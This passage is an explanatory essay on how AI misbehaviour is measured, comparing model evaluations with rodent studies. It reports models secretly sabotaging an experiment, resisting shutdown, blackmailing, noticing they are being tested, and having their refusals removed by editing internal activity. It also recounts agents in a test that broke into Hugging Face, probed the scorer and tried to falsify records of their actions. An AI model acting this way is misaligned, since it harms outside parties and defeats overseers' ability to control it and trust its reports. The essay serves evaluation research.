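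Newer results are mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a fictional research job that included an experiment they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those (58 percent) and in four of the other eight (50 percent). With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the large drop seen with Claude's blackmail.

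Suspicion could even encourage misbehavior. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote that getting around the shutdown might be the real puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the failures after an advance warning. The researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume that the announcement is part of the challenge. To know whether suspicion caused the failures, we would also need to know how often it appeared when the model complied.

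Researchers can make tests harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues had two models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for standard coding tests but 0.79 for tests built from real developers' conversations, about the same as for genuine use (0.81). Neither judge was a model under test, so the scores show only how artificial the transcripts looked to the judges. A model may also recognize a test without saying so, which makes a transcript that never mentions a test hard to interpret.

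### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

In some ways, AI models are much easier to study than rodents. A mouse can enter a plus maze for the first time only once, but researchers can restart a model with no memory of the last run, change one sentence of the prompt and compare the results. With access to a model's internals, they can also intervene on a suspected cause. Gupta and colleagues praise an experiment by Arditi and colleagues that found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing harmful requests. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing, but their general abilities stayed about the same. This resembles silencing the prefrontal cortex in the helplessness experiments, and a similar intervention could help explain shutdown resistance.

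Running one scenario thousands of times has the same limitation as testing thousands of mice in one laboratory. It gives a precise rate for that scenario, but that rate may be far from the average across many scenarios. Researchers therefore learn more by spreading the same number of runs over different scenarios.

Even then, the average is fair only if researchers choose the scenarios at random, and they often don't. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them mainly by testing them on two models, one of them Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate in another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version of a scenario that would make it fail. Their results are good evidence that these failures can happen, but not of how common they are or which models are safest.

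Models also learn from human writing, which includes stories about machines that resist shutdown. Published accounts of the tests, including their scenarios, can enter the training data of later models. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has made substantial progress on its older blackmail tests. That could reflect a broad improvement or only better behavior in situations that resemble those tests, and researchers need unfamiliar scenarios to tell which. Even the original results are ambiguous because a model that resists shutdown, unlike a rat that floats in a swim test, might be imitating characters it has read about.

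Shared biology also supports inferring inner states from rodent behavior. Rats and people inherited similar brain regions for responding to threats, which gives some reason to expect similar states even before any testing. Language models lack that common ancestry, and they resemble people largely because they were trained on what people wrote. A model's statement that it fears deletion is therefore weaker evidence of fear than a similar statement from a person.

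Summerfield and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly. They accept that researchers sometimes have good reason to publish early, because a thorough study might appear after developers have replaced the models it tested.

### Real harm with an uncertain motive

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in did real harm, so the main uncertainty was the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, then examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

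METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and had become confident that no legitimate solution existed. They already had a way to produce the answers the test required, but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, so stolen solutions would have been of little use to them. This is stronger evidence than the agents' stated reasons alone, because it also rests on what they stood to gain.

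The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, although the behavior alone might suggest that they wanted to deceive the people overseeing them. They showed little interest in hiding this reasoning, which anyone with full access to the transcripts could read. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to expect a scorer to read it, so their openness is only modest evidence that they did not mean to deceive people.

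The agents also did not seem to care only about their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group useful information. These agents often had little left to lose, but METR also found a general inclination to help other agents. Ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the attack, because agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment.

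METR's evidence about the motive is limited. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions, and METR had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to read so many long transcripts. METR also could not run the main model involved, so it could not test whether changing the supposed cause changed the behavior. Researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, but tell half of them that the scorer checked only the final answer. If only the other half tried to investigate the scorer, METR's explanation would be much better supported.

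The agents did break into another company's systems, even if the attack was an artifact of a faulty test whose impossible task resembled a tank with no exit. Likewise, a rat in the swim test is floating whether it is despairing or saving energy, and a model that ignores a shutdown order because its instructions conflict has still failed to stop. Google DeepMind similarly saw its own results as evidence that unclear instructions could lead to harmful accidents.

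The agents' motive matters most for deciding how to prevent the next incident. If they attacked Hugging Face only because they misunderstood the scoring, explaining the scoring to them might have been enough. If they would help one another cheat on any test, OpenAI would need to change how it trains them.
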